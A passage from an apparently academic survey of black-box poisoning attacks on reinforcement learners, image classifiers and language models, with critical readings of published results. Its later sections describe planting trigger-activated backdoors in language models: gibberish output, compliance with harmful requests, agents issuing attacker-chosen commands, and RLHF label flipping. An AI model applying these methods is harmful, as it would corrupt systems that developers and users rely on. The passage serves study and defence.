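### What an uninformed attacker can achieve in a linear MDP

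Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues partly answer this question by giving conditions under which an uninformed attacker succeeds. Their two-stage attack first makes the target policy attractive and then penalizes departures from it. Before the first stage, the attacker looks for a weighting of the features that ranks the target action first in every relevant state, which requires no data. The attacker then reports rewards that make the learner's long-term values follow this weighting. This requires estimating how each action affects the value of the next state, which is easier than estimating all the transition probabilities. Once the margin of error is small enough, the attacker holds these rewards constant, and the learner settles on the target policy.

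The attacker uses the records from this stage to estimate how much better each non-target action could be than the target action. In the second stage, it must penalize non-target actions by more than this advantage everywhere and leave target actions unpenalized.

The bandit with three arms shows why both stages are necessary. The weighting (0, −1) gives the target −1 and the other arms −2, so the check before the first stage succeeds. But a penalty that is zero for the target can depend only on the first feature, so subtracting $u$ from the second arm adds $u$ to the third. The second arm needs a penalty of more than 2, and the third must not gain, so no suitable penalty exists. The attacker could make the target look best for a while by changing the target's own rewards, but could not stop changing them.

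The attack's cost bound of order $T^{3/4}$ also contains factors that depend on the environment. With them it reads

$$d^{3/2}H^{5/2}S\,T^{3/4},$$

leaving out logarithms. With 10 features, 10 steps and 10 states, the factor in front of $T^{3/4}$ is 100,000. An attacker who changed every reward by the largest possible amount would make a total change of $10T$. Ignoring other constants, the bound falls below this only after $10^{16}$ episodes.

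The proof assumes that the attacker has the right features, which in a real task may be as hard to find as the rewards. It also assumes that the attacker has a "certified" set of states in which all the checks hold. Every episode must begin in this set, and no action may lead out of it, so it has to include every state the learner can reach. By contrast, the informed attacker's test only has to hold in states that the target policy visits.

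The theorem assumes that the learner is optimistic and model-based, such as UCRL2, that the first stage succeeds, and that the learner's regret stays low after the rewards change. The switch between stages depends on this last condition, which Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues do not prove. They describe the support for their black-box attack as mainly empirical.

The proof also contains an error that affects environments with limited rewards. If a penalty would push a reward below zero, the attacker reports zero instead. The proof assumes this makes the non-target action look worse than the full penalty would, but it makes the action look better. In the example with states A and B, the second-stage check allows a penalty of 1.5 for moving from A, but the true reward of 1 can fall only to 0. The learner therefore still prefers to move, even though the check succeeded. The guarantee holds only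 with the added condition that every penalty keeps the reward within the permitted range.

If any check fails, the algorithm returns "non-attackable". This label is misleading because the margins of error alone can make the second check fail when there are too few records. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues acknowledge that an attack might still succeed if it used another set of states or other kinds of rewards, or if it changed over time.

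### Tests on simulated control tasks

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested their predictions on three standard control tasks: Half-Cheetah, a two-legged robot that runs; MountainCar, a car that must swing back and forth to climb a hill; and Pendulum. None of these is a linear MDP, so they used a method called CTRL to learn features that make each task approximately linear, then solved the program for each learned version. Training is random, so different runs on the same task produced different features, and the program predicted that some versions were vulnerable and others robust.

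They collected 100 versions with each prediction and attacked each for up to 20,000 episodes. For the target policies, they trained the robot to run backwards, the car to climb the opposite hill and the pendulum to stay at a right angle. They judged each attack by whether the attacker's changes tapered off and whether the learner adopted the target behavior.

| Task | Predicted vulnerable: changes tapered off | Predicted vulnerable: learner adopted target | Predicted robust: attack failed, judged by changes | Predicted robust: attack failed, judged by behavior |
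|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The predictions were therefore right in most cases. They were less reliable for versions that looked robust, where up to 12% of attacks succeeded. Wrongly predicting robustness is the more dangerous mistake for someone who relies on the prediction. The failed attacks are also weaker evidence than the successful ones, since a different attack might have worked. The researchers also ran an attack by Xu and Singh for comparison, but the main results give a single percentage for each task and prediction. They therefore do not show how much the uninformed attacker lost by having to estimate the environment.

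The paper warns in its theoretical part that the program's predictions might not hold for the original tasks, but claims in its conclusion that the program accurately predicts success there. The warning is better supported, because some learned versions of the same task, Half-Cheetah, came out as vulnerable and others as robust. The prediction therefore depends partly on the features. The experiments show that the program can predict how an attack will go against a learner that uses those features. A learner with other features, or none, might be easy to steer in the same task, as plain UCB is in the bandit with three arms.

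## Do black-box attacks work on deep reinforcement learning?

In *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (2017), Behzadan and Munir attacked a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q-values, by altering the states it received. Their attacker could not read the network, so it planned each change on a substitute model it had trained.

In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network replaces the table of values, so the learner can handle continuous states and actions, such as the joint angles of a robot. The proofs for U2, LCB-H and the mixed attack do not apply, because they need a finite list of states and actions and a learner with a guarantee. The evidence comes instead from experiments, mostly on the same few simulated tasks. Besides MountainCar and HalfCheetah, these include CartPole, where the learner balances a pole on a cart, Acrobot, where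 it swings up a jointed arm, and LunarLander, where it lands a spacecraft. They also include Hopper, Walker2d and Swimmer, where, as in HalfCheetah, a simulated robot has to move forward.

### Planning the attack on an imitation of the learner

VA2C-P, the attack by Sun and colleagues, targets learners that alternate between collecting data with their current policy and updating the policy from those data. The attacker sees each round's data before the update. To decide which rewards to change, it takes each reward in the round in turn, alters it slightly, runs the learner's update on its own copy of the policy, and estimates how much reward the new policy would collect. For two of the tested algorithms, a round has 80 records, so a single step of the search takes 80 trial updates. The copy is exact if the attacker can read the learner's network. Otherwise, the attacker trains an imitation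 using the learner's own algorithm.

The attacker also trains a network on the true rewards to estimate how good each state is. The learner receives the poisoned rewards, so the attacker's estimates can become better than the learner's.

The attacker may poison only some rounds, so it chooses those in which poisoning would change the policy most. If 100 rounds remain and it may still attack 20 of them, it attacks when the predicted change is among the largest 20% so far. Sun and colleagues prove that a small enough change in the policy can do only limited damage, but a large change is not necessarily harmful and could even improve the policy.

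VA2C-P was tested on CartPole, LunarLander, Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah against four algorithms (VPG, PPO, A2C and ACKTR), with results averaged over 10 runs. The attacker could poison only a limited share of rounds and make only a limited change in each. The baselines were no attack, random changes in random rounds, and a version of VA2C-P that planned its changes but picked its rounds at random. In almost all cases, VA2C-P lowered the learner's rewards more than either of the other attacks. Random changes often did little and sometimes helped the learner.

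In these main tests, the attacker could read the learner's network. Sun and colleagues also ran the attack with an imitation of the network and found that it still worked, but less well. They show the gap only in a plot, without exact numbers. The comparison does not show what would happen if the attacker got the algorithm wrong and imitated a PPO learner with A2C.

In a second set of tests, the attacker's target policy was to always go right in CartPole and LunarLander. VA2C-P taught learners this policy whether it changed states, actions or rewards. Sun and colleagues compared it with a version of Behzadan and Munir's attack that had full access to the learner's network. That attack mostly failed, even with much larger changes. It nudges the observed state until the target action becomes the most likely, which is enough for a deep Q-network that always takes the action with the highest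 value. But the learners in these tests pick actions at random, weighted by probability, so if the attack raises the target action's probability to 0.51, the learner still does something else 49% of the time.

VA2C-P can also attack learners that reuse old data, such as SAC. When this was tested, the attacker could change, in every round, the sample of old records that the learner drew for each update. This requires access to the inside of the training program, so the result is weak evidence of what an outsider could do.

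The attacker in Xu, Qu and Rabinovich's work changes terrain or wind. It uses a stand-in learner instead of knowledge of the victim's algorithm, but its hundreds of rehearsals give it a great deal of experience of the task. *Transferable Environment Poisoning* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2021), an earlier attack on the environment itself, needs finite sets of states and actions. The maze test of Li and colleagues needs them too, and neither is evidence about deep learners.

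### Penalties that need no model of the learner

Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the imitation. Their attacker does not know the algorithm, the rewards or the transitions, and does not store past data. It wants the learner to end up with a bad policy, no matter which. Before training starts, the attacker generates a random policy, which it then uses in one of two ways.

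In the "action evasion" attack, the attacker subtracts a fixed amount from the reward whenever the learner's action is close to the one the random policy would take. The learner learns to avoid those actions, some of which may be essential. Suppose a maze has 10 junctions, and only one of the four directions at each junction leads to the exit. If the attacker forbids one direction at random at each junction, the chance that the whole route stays open is $0.75^{10}$, or about 6%. In an open field the attack would do little harm, because the learner could walk around each forbidden step. The "action inducing" attack, meant for such cases, penalizes every action that is not close to the random policy's, so the learner ends up wandering at random.

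Xu and colleagues tested both attacks on all eight tasks, using two versions of deep Q-learning on the four simpler tasks and DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO on the robot tasks. They ran each experiment 10 times. After every stage of training, they measured how well the learner's policy performed without interference, and they reported the best of these scores. By this measure, an attack succeeds only if the learner never has a good policy.

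In the Hopper task, where a policy can score about 4,000, the average best scores were as follows.

| Learner and attack | 0.1% of steps changed | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, random times | 3,468 | 3,414 | 3,355 | 3,492 |
| SAC, action evasion | 3,463 | 3,335 | 2,220 | 55 |
| SAC, action inducing | 3,397 | 3,489 | 2,224 | 2,901 |
| TD3, random times | 3,580 | 3,524 | 3,482 | 3,021 |
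| TD3, action evasion | 3,443 | 2,845 | 159 | 23 |
| TD3, action inducing | 3,452 | 3,072 | 963 | 1,501 |

With 2% of steps changed, action evasion left both learners unable to hop. At smaller budgets, the results varied widely between runs. For SAC under action evasion at 1%, the paper reports an average of 2,220 and a variance of 1,134. The second figure is more likely a standard deviation, in which case the attack ruined some runs and hardly affected others. This variation may also explain why action inducing appears to do worse with a larger budget.

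The attacker could change the reward on only 2% of steps, but each change was large. In Hopper the attacker subtracted 25 units at a time, while even a very good policy earns about 4 per step. Over 600,000 steps, 12,000 changes add up to 300,000 units, about a seventh of what a learner scoring 3,500 per 1,000-step episode would earn in that time. Across the eight tasks, a single change was between 3 and 7 times the range of average rewards per step. Xu and colleagues also capped the total change in each episode and say they kept this cap below the difference between the best and worst possible scores, but their settings break this rule in three tasks. In MountainCar, for example, the scores differ by at most 100, but the attacker could change 200 units per episode.

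The baseline in the table, which changes rewards at random times, is also easy to beat. Its changes don't depend on what the learner does, so if all episodes have the same length, it lowers every policy's expected score by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. An attack that looks more harmful, flipping the sign of each reward until the budget runs out, did about as well as this baseline when the attacker could change 1% of steps in Hopper and HalfCheetah.

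The attacks failed against one version of deep Q-learning in LunarLander. Xu and colleagues suggest that this may be because that learner does not learn efficiently enough there to meet their assumption. The better attack also varied by case. Action evasion was much stronger in HalfCheetah with DDPG, and action inducing was much stronger in MountainCar with deep Q-learning. An attacker who knew nothing about the task would have to choose between them without knowing which was likely to work better.

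The attacker also had help with its settings. Xu and colleagues based the size of the penalty on the range of scores in each task, and for some tasks they found the top of that range by training a learner on the task without any attack. For each robot and each attack, they also chose how close an action had to be to the random policy's to count as "close". A wide range of these thresholds worked in a test with TD3 in Hopper, but that test put no limit on how many steps the attacker could change.

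The penalty is the less serious of these problems. Even an attacker with little memory could record the largest true reward seen during training and use it to set the penalty. Finding the best radius is harder, because the attacker learns how well a radius works only after a complete attack, and the victim may train only once.

Xu and colleagues also measured how much knowing the task helps the attacker. They replaced the random policy in the action-evasion attack with one that had already learned to perform well. The learner then lost points for acting as an expert would, and in most cases the attack had much more influence. As with VA2C-P, they plot the difference but give no numbers. They note that a black-box attacker would not have such a policy before training begins.

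### Where the target policy comes from

Xu and Singh wanted the learner to adopt a particular target policy. Their penalty is $\Delta$ times the distance between the learner's action and the target action. If $V$ and $\hat V$ are a policy's expected scores under the true and the poisoned rewards, the lead of the target policy $\pi^{\dagger}$ over any other policy $\pi$ becomes

$$\hat V^{\pi^{\dagger}}-\hat V^{\pi}=\big(V^{\pi^{\dagger}}-V^{\pi}\big)+\Delta\cdot D(\pi,\pi^{\dagger}),$$

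where $D$ adds up the expected distances from the target actions over an episode in which the learner follows $\pi$. Suppose episodes have 1,000 steps, and another policy earns 1,000 more than the target while differing from it by 0.1 per step. Then $D$ is 100, and $\Delta$ has to be above 10. If the better policy differed by only 0.01 per step, $\Delta$ would have to be above 100. With continuous actions, an attacker who cannot afford this may have to settle for a learner that acts roughly like the target. Xu and Singh prove that no other attack gives the target a larger lead, provided that it changes each reward by at most $\Delta$ times the distance.

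The experiments used three kinds of target policy: a random one, a "medium" one that performed moderately well, and an "expert" one that performed as well as a good learner can. The table shows some of the results, each averaged over 10 runs. In CartPole and Acrobot, the distance is the share of steps in which the learner departed from the target policy.

| Task and learner | Target | Distance without attack | Distance with attack | Average change per step |
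|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot, deep Q-learning | Random | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Acrobot, deep Q-learning | Expert | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| CartPole, deep Q-learning | Random | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| CartPole, deep Q-learning | Expert | 0.44 | 0.24 | 1.20 |
| Hopper, DDPG | Random | 0.42 | 0.08 | 1.6 |
| Hopper, DDPG | Expert | 0.52 | 0.21 | 4.2 |
| Walker2d, SAC | Random | 0.31 | 0.10 | 3.0 |
| Walker2d, SAC | Expert | 0.54 | 0.30 | 9.0 |

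The attack moved every learner towards its target, and random targets were easier to teach than expert ones. Xu and Singh describe the budgets as limited, but the changes in the last column are hard to call limited for the expert targets. In CartPole, the learner earns 1 per step, and the attacker changed rewards by an average of 1.2 per step. In Walker2d, the expert policy scores 4,622 in an episode of up to 1,000 steps, which is less than 5 per step if it stays upright throughout. The attacker changed rewards by an average of 9 per step, and the learner's actions were still 0.30 away from the target on average.

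An attacker can choose a random target without knowing the task, but few attackers would want one. To get the medium and expert targets, Xu and Singh trained a learner in the victim's own environment and saved its policy along the way. An attacker who can do this has a working copy of the environment and could use it to measure the rewards and transitions it supposedly does not know. Xu and Singh had ruled out such policies for a black-box attacker a year earlier, in their work with Zeng. An attacker without a copy could describe a simple target, such as always going right. It might also observe someone else performing the task, but would then need to turn those observations into an action for every state.

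The penalty $\Delta$ also depends on the task. In the table, it was 5 for the two simpler tasks, 20 for Hopper and 30 for Walker2d. Xu and Singh used larger values in HalfCheetah than in MountainCar because HalfCheetah's true rewards are larger. When $\Delta$ was very small, the learner sometimes behaved almost as if there were no attack.

In another test, the attack stopped once it had used up a fixed budget. In MountainCar, the largest budget was 0.3 per step over 240,000 steps, or 72,000 units, with penalties of 3. The learner moved quickly towards the target and stayed near it long after the attack ended. It drifted back slowly because it seldom tried non-target actions and so seldom saw their true rewards.

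For comparison, they tested an attack that adds 3 to the reward for each target action and subtracts 3 for every other action. This attack changes the reward at every step, so the same budget lasts for only 24,000 steps, a tenth of the training. After that, the unaltered rewards contradict what the attack taught the learner, and it soon unlearns the target. This result supports the advice from bandit theory to leave the rewards for target actions unchanged.

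Xu and Singh also compared their attack with VA2C-P, which had access to the learner's network. The learner used PPO on the Swimmer task, and the attacks tried to make it take the same action in every state. Both worked about equally well, and Xu and Singh's ran about 50 times faster. This is weak evidence that knowing the learner adds nothing, because the test was unusual in two ways. The attackers could poison every round, so VA2C-P gained nothing from being able to pick the most vulnerable ones. The budget was also generous, letting VA2C-P change a typical reward by 0.5 when a good policy in Swimmer earns about 0.12 per step. Xu and Singh call the comparison unfair, because VA2C-P has more knowledge and because they had to adapt their own attack to a limit it was not designed for.

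These figures come from the 2023 version of the study. In the 2025 journal version, Xu and Singh again report that the attack leads various learners to various targets on a limited budget.

### Poisoning a stored dataset

An attacker who edits a stored dataset cannot influence which data the learner collects. False rewards can keep a live learner away from the right states, so it may never find out how well a good policy works. In a stored dataset, the good behavior remains in the data even if the attacker changes the rewards. Algorithms for stored data also tend to be "pessimistic", meaning that they avoid actions the data do not cover, because they cannot test them.

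Xu, Gumaste and Singh (2024), in *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning*, turn this pessimism into an assumption about the learner. Let $\Pi_\mu$ be the set of policies that the data cover, and $J_R(\pi)$ the score of policy $\pi$ under rewards $R$. They assume that any efficient algorithm finds a policy within $\delta$ of the best one in $\Pi_\mu$. If the attacker replaces $R$ with false rewards $\hat R$, the learner will do the same for $\hat R$. It will end up with a bad policy if some bad policy $\pi_1$ in the set satisfies

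$$J_{\hat R}(\pi_1)>J_{\hat R}(\pi_2)+\delta \quad\text{for every good policy } \pi_2 \text{ in } \Pi_\mu .$$

Suppose the data cover one policy that scores 100 and one that scores 20, and $\delta$ is 5. The attacker then has to change the difference between the two scores by more than 85.

In what Xu and colleagues call the policy contrast attack, the attacker has the whole dataset but does not know which algorithm the learner will use and never sees the training. To find out which policies to make look better or worse, the attacker trains its own learners on the data. It first flips the sign of every reward and trains a policy, which will be close to the worst that can be learned from the data. It then trains a good policy on the true rewards, lowers the rewards for actions similar to that policy's, trains the next good policy, and so on, five times in all. Finally, it raises the recorded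 rewards for actions close to the bad policy's and lowers them for actions close to any of the good policies'.

The trained policies are again substitutes for the learner. Sun and colleagues let their attacker imitate the learner with the learner's own algorithm. Xu and colleagues ran a stricter test by always giving the attacker a different algorithm, for example IQL when the learner used TD3-BC. But they didn't also run the attack with the matching algorithm, so we can't tell from their experiments how much not knowing the learner's algorithm weakened the attack.

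The data came from D4RL, a standard collection for offline reinforcement learning, which scales scores so that an expert gets about 100. Its "medium" sets record a mediocre policy, its "medium-expert" sets mix that policy's data with an expert's, and its "medium-replay" sets contain all the data a learner collected while training to the mediocre level. The total change made by each attack was at most that of flipping the signs of 30% of the rewards. The baselines were flipping the signs of a random 30% of the rewards and two attacks using random policies, which Xu and colleagues adapted from the 2022 work. The table gives the average final score over five runs.

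| Dataset and learner | No attack | Policy contrast | 30% flipped at random | Random policy, "promote" | Random policy, "invert" | All rewards flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium-expert, TD3-BC | 91.0 | 76.2 | 89.8 | 89.0 | 81.3 | 13.1 |
| Hopper medium-expert, TD3-BC | 105.9 | 82.1 | 99.8 | 88.2 | 97.4 | 16.9 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay, IQL | 44.3 | 37.8 | 43.5 | 1.7 | 43.9 | 1.1 |
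| Walker2d medium, CQL | 81.8 | 73.1 | 77.4 | 77.5 | 80.1 | 67.7 |
| Walker2d medium-replay, IQL | 80.2 | 31.9 | 78.7 | 60.2 | 37.5 | −0.2 |
| Hopper medium-replay, CQL | 85.2 | 30.3 | 25.1 | 86.1 | 19.2 | 0.7 |

Policy contrast lowered the total score across the six datasets by 32%, compared with 26% for the best baseline with the same budget. But on four of the six datasets, the learner kept at least three quarters of its score, a much weaker effect than the collapse of the live learners in Hopper.

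Baselines also did more damage than policy contrast on two datasets. In HalfCheetah medium-replay, one of the random-policy attacks brought the score down to 1.7, while policy contrast left it at 37.8. In Hopper medium-replay, flipping rewards at random did slightly more damage than policy contrast, and the other random-policy attack did even more. Studying the data first therefore did not always help the attacker. Because each dataset appears with only one learner, the table cannot show whether the data or the algorithm made the difference.

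The last column suggests that the budget limits the attacker more than not knowing the environment or the algorithm does. Anyone can flip the sign of every reward without that knowledge. Xu and colleagues consider this attack impractical because it changes every nonzero reward, but in five of the six cases it left the learner with a very low score. The exception is Walker2d medium, where the learner still scored 67.7. All the data there come from a single mediocre policy, so a learner that stays close to the data has little room to get worse. Policy contrast did more than half as much damage as flipping every reward in Walker2d medium, but only about a fifth as much in HalfCheetah medium-expert.

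The attacker can choose its settings here without information from the victim's task. It has the dataset, so it can work out how large its changes can be and how many actions they can affect within its budget. The remaining setting, the number of good policies, made little difference when Xu and colleagues varied it from 3 to 15. Raising only the bad policy or lowering only the good ones did less damage than doing both.

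The attack did more damage with a larger total budget. Halving the largest permitted change to a single reward made the attack slightly stronger. With smaller changes, the same total covers more records, so the false rewards affect more of the policies that the learner might choose.

In a last test, Xu and colleagues trained four learners on the same poisoned version of the Hopper medium-expert data. The attack harmed all four, but AWAC did much better than TD3-BC, CQL and ReBRAC. An attacker who did not know the algorithm could therefore do some harm, but could not have predicted how much.

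## Does ignorance matter less when a model is trained on collected data?

Companies that train image classifiers and language models collect much of their data from the web, where anyone can publish. An attacker can contribute data this way, but only once, before training begins, and sees neither the learner nor most of the other data. The attacker therefore cannot do the kind of exploration that U2 and LCB-H depend on. Instead, the attacker prepares data that affect a substitute model, or that should affect any model, and hopes that the attack transfers, meaning that it also affects the victim's model.

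### Poisoned images and unfamiliar networks

In supervised learning, the learner receives examples with labels, such as photographs marked "frog" or "airplane". In one common attack, the attacker wants the finished network to misclassify a single photograph, the target image $x_t$. A network first turns an image $x$ into a list of features $f(x)$ and then chooses a label based on those features. In the feature collision attack, the attacker takes an ordinary base image $x_b$ and searches for a poisoned image

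$$x_p=\arg\min_x\ \|f(x)-f(x_t)\|_2^2+\beta\,\|x-x_b\|_2^2 .$$

The first term pulls the features towards those of the target image, and the second keeps the picture looking like the base image. If the base image shows a frog and the target an airplane, people still see a frog and label it correctly. A network that learns from this example will tend to call the airplane a frog too. However, the attacker has calculated the changes for one particular $f$, and they may barely move the features in another network.

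Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, re-tested published attacks of this kind. The original experiments used different networks, datasets and limits on the changes to each image, and some ran only ten trials. Schwarzschild and colleagues first recreated each attack's original conditions, but ran 100 trials with randomly chosen images. They then changed one condition at a time. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

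| Attack | Original conditions | Unfamiliar network | Common training practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 4% | 51% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 16% | 12% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 2% | 11% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 86% | 1% |

Convex polytope uses several poisoned images whose features surround those of the target. The two backdoor attacks make the network misclassify any image that contains a trigger, here a small patch. "Unfamiliar" means the victim's network had a different design from the one the attacker used. Schwarzschild and colleagues call this a black-box test, although the attacker may still know a lot about the data and the training. The last column adds normalization, random cropping and flipping of the training images, along with a widely used optimizer. The paper gives two figures for convex polytope under these practices, 12% in one place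 and 19% in another.

The clean-label backdoor was already tested on a different network under its original conditions, so its first two figures are the same. Its success rate still fell sharply under common training practices. An attack that works on an unknown network can therefore fail because the attacker does not know the training procedure. Feature collision also depended on details of the target, succeeding in only 7% of trials when the finished network was given a mirror image of the target photograph.

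Schwarzschild and colleagues then compared the attacks under the same conditions. In one test, the attacker could poison 25 of 2,500 training images and had access to one trained network. The strongest attack was Bullseye Polytope, a refinement of convex polytope. It succeeded in 85% of trials when the victim used that network and in 8.5% when the victim used a different one. On a second dataset, the figures were 100% and 10.5%. No other attack succeeded in more than 10.5% of trials against unfamiliar networks.

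Those victims kept the trained network's features fixed and learned only the last step. Witches' Brew, an attack designed for networks trained from scratch, transferred better, but its success depended on the victim's design. Poisoned images prepared on a ResNet-18 network succeeded in 45% of trials against new ResNet-18 networks, 25% against MobileNetV2 and 8% against VGG11.

An attacker can reduce this dependence by preparing the images on several networks at once. With 250 poisoned images out of 2,500, this raised the success of feature collision against unfamiliar networks from 17% to 69%. Its success against the known network fell from 93% to 79%, because the images were no longer tailored to one design. But a tenth of the data is a large share for an outsider to poison. When Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for ten common objects, no website supplied more than 14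 of the first 100 results. With 50 poisoned images, using several networks raised success only from 7% to 19.5%.

They also found that the poisoned share of a dataset poorly predicts an attack's success. With the share fixed at 1%, the convex polytope attack succeeded every time with 5 poisoned images out of 500, but 26% of the time with 500 out of 50,000. Between the same two sizes, the clean-label backdoor's success rate rose from 6% to 92%.

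*Pick Your Poison* (2026) applies similar planning to language models. Its attacker tests some sets of poisoned examples, trains a model to predict which other sets would be strongest, and updates that model as more results come in. The attacker still needs something to test the sets on, and the results may not carry over to a victim that trains differently.

### Planted associations in language models

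Developers first pretrain a language model on a huge collection of text, then adjust it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Earlier studies of poisoned pretraining data assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%. For a model that learns from 260 billion tokens, or fragments of words, a 0.1% share would be 260 million tokens.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that an attacker may need far less. The researchers, from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, designed to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed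 with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

The attacker did not need to know the model's size or how much clean text it would learn from. The attacker also did not have to prepare the documents on a substitute model, probably because all language models learn to continue text the way their training data do, whereas a poisoned image works through the features of a particular network. Clean text rarely contains the trigger, so it does not contradict the false association. In the linear bandit with three arms, by contrast, true rewards for the target kept contradicting the attacker's false ones.

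Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a second behavior, switching from English to German. They continued training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters while varying the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. Poisoned examples worked less well when many appeared in the same training step, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate steps to learn the association.

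In fine-tuning, a later stage that uses a smaller and more selective dataset, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success. They obtained similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could fine-tune only through OpenAI's public service.

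However, the number of examples an attacker needs varies with the behavior. *SilentCall* (2026) examines a hidden behavior in models that can call software tools, using 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters. The attack never succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and succeeded regularly only with about 1,000 or more. With 750, it could fail even when they made up 49% of the data. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the model was more likely to show the behavior without the trigger, which could reveal the attack.

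The kind of clean data can also matter. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data with clean data can make the poisoned data more effective. In its experiments, a model picked up a habit of answering in German when the clean data were sequences of numbers. The effect weakened when ordinary instructions and answers were added to the clean data, and disappeared when the clean data contained nothing else. An attacker who cannot see the rest of the dataset would not know which outcome to expect.

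For an attacker who wants to make a model worse in general, the poisoned share does matter. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared models trained on randomly poisoned text with otherwise identical clean ones and found that the relative increase in perplexity on clean text was roughly

$$\Delta\approx C\,\varepsilon^{a},$$

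where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share. An attacker facing 20 times as much clean text needs about 20 times as much poison just to keep $\varepsilon$ the same. Both $C$ and $a$ also change with the model's size and the length of training, so the attacker cannot predict the damage without knowing them. If $a$ were 0.5, cutting the poisoned share to a quarter would halve the damage, but if $a$ were 1, it would reduce the damage to a quarter.

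All these experiments put the poison directly into the training data, but a real attacker's text would first have to survive the collection process. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) follows planted text from web pages through crawling, text extraction and quality filtering. It notes that earlier work concentrated on small sources such as Wikipedia, which supplies only 0.067% of the documents in one modern collection. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that planted text can get through realistic versions of this process. But an attacker who needs 250 documents in the final dataset may have to publish many more, without knowing how many the filters will remove.

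### Whether the behavior survives later training

When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean text alone, the language switching they had planted slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had introduced it. They did not test whether their planted behaviors survive realistic later training.

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that poisoning 90 of the 4,500 fine-tuning examples of refusing harmful requests, or 2%, was enough to make a model comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained a trigger. When they then trained the models on clean data about people's preferences between pairs of answers, the attack's success rate fell almost to zero in all four models, which had between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters.

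Hu and colleagues' result for poison in pretraining data is less reassuring. Their attacker knows nothing about the model's design, the rest of the data or the later stages of training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with up to 0.1% of the text poisoned. They then used three stages of clean training to turn the models into agents that carry out commands on a computer. The poison was designed to make an agent issue a fixed command chosen by the attacker when a trigger appeared.

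With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts, and the two smaller agents did so on 51.9% and 13.1%. With the other kind, the largest agent did so on only 10.5%. The rates for a single attempt would be lower.

The attacker's ignorance of the later training affected which poisoned documents worked. Some documents imitated conversations with an agent, but the attacker had to guess the conversation format and guessed wrong. Others did not depend on any format. With the more effective trigger, the first kind succeeded on 3.2% of prompts in the largest agent and the second on 92.7%. Hu and colleagues did not test documents in the right format, so it is unclear how much of this gap came from the wrong guess. An attacker could still use the second kind without knowing the format.

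The clean training probably had different effects in the two studies because the models learned different things from it. In Sanderson and colleagues' study, the models learned from preference data to refuse harmful requests, which directly opposed the planted behavior. Hu and colleagues suggest that their agents learned how to use commands in the later stages without unlearning the false association. An attacker who does not know what the developer will train the model to do next cannot predict whether that training will counteract the planted behavior.

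Hu and colleagues' results also suggest that 250 documents would not be enough for every behavior. In single runs with the largest model and the less effective trigger, the attack succeeded on 20.0% of prompts when 0.1% of the text was poisoned, and on 1.4% when 0.0005% was poisoned, or 2,500 documents. These results are not directly comparable with those of Souly and colleagues, who measured success before any later training. Hu and colleagues also tested only a fixed command, so it remains unknown whether an attacker could as reliably plant a behavior that adapts to the situation.

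### Preference data

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two answers to the same prompt, and the model learns to give answers like the chosen ones. Some methods, such as PPO, first train a separate reward model on the choices. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on stored choices without a reward model. An attacker can poison either method by flipping labels, so that the rejected answer counts as the preferred one.

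Planting a crude association this way requires little knowledge. Sanderson and colleagues flipped randomly selected labels on prompts that contained a trigger. With DPO, flipping 2% of the labels made the smallest model comply with every triggered harmful request in their test. With PPO, even 5% had little effect unless the fine-tuning data were poisoned too. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know the model's parameters, but it helps to know which training method the developer will use.

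*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* considers an attacker with a more precise aim, making a model trained with DPO adopt a particular target policy with as few flips as possible. In its simplified model, each answer $a$ to a prompt $s$ has known features $\psi(s,a)$, and the learner finds a list of weights $\theta$ for them. Let $o_i$ be 1 if the label of comparison $i$ prefers answer $a_i$ to $a_i'$, and −1 otherwise. Flipping that label changes the gradient of the training loss, which determines how the weights move, by

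$$v_i=o_i\,\beta\,\big(\psi(s_i,a_i)-\psi(s_i,a_i')\big),$$

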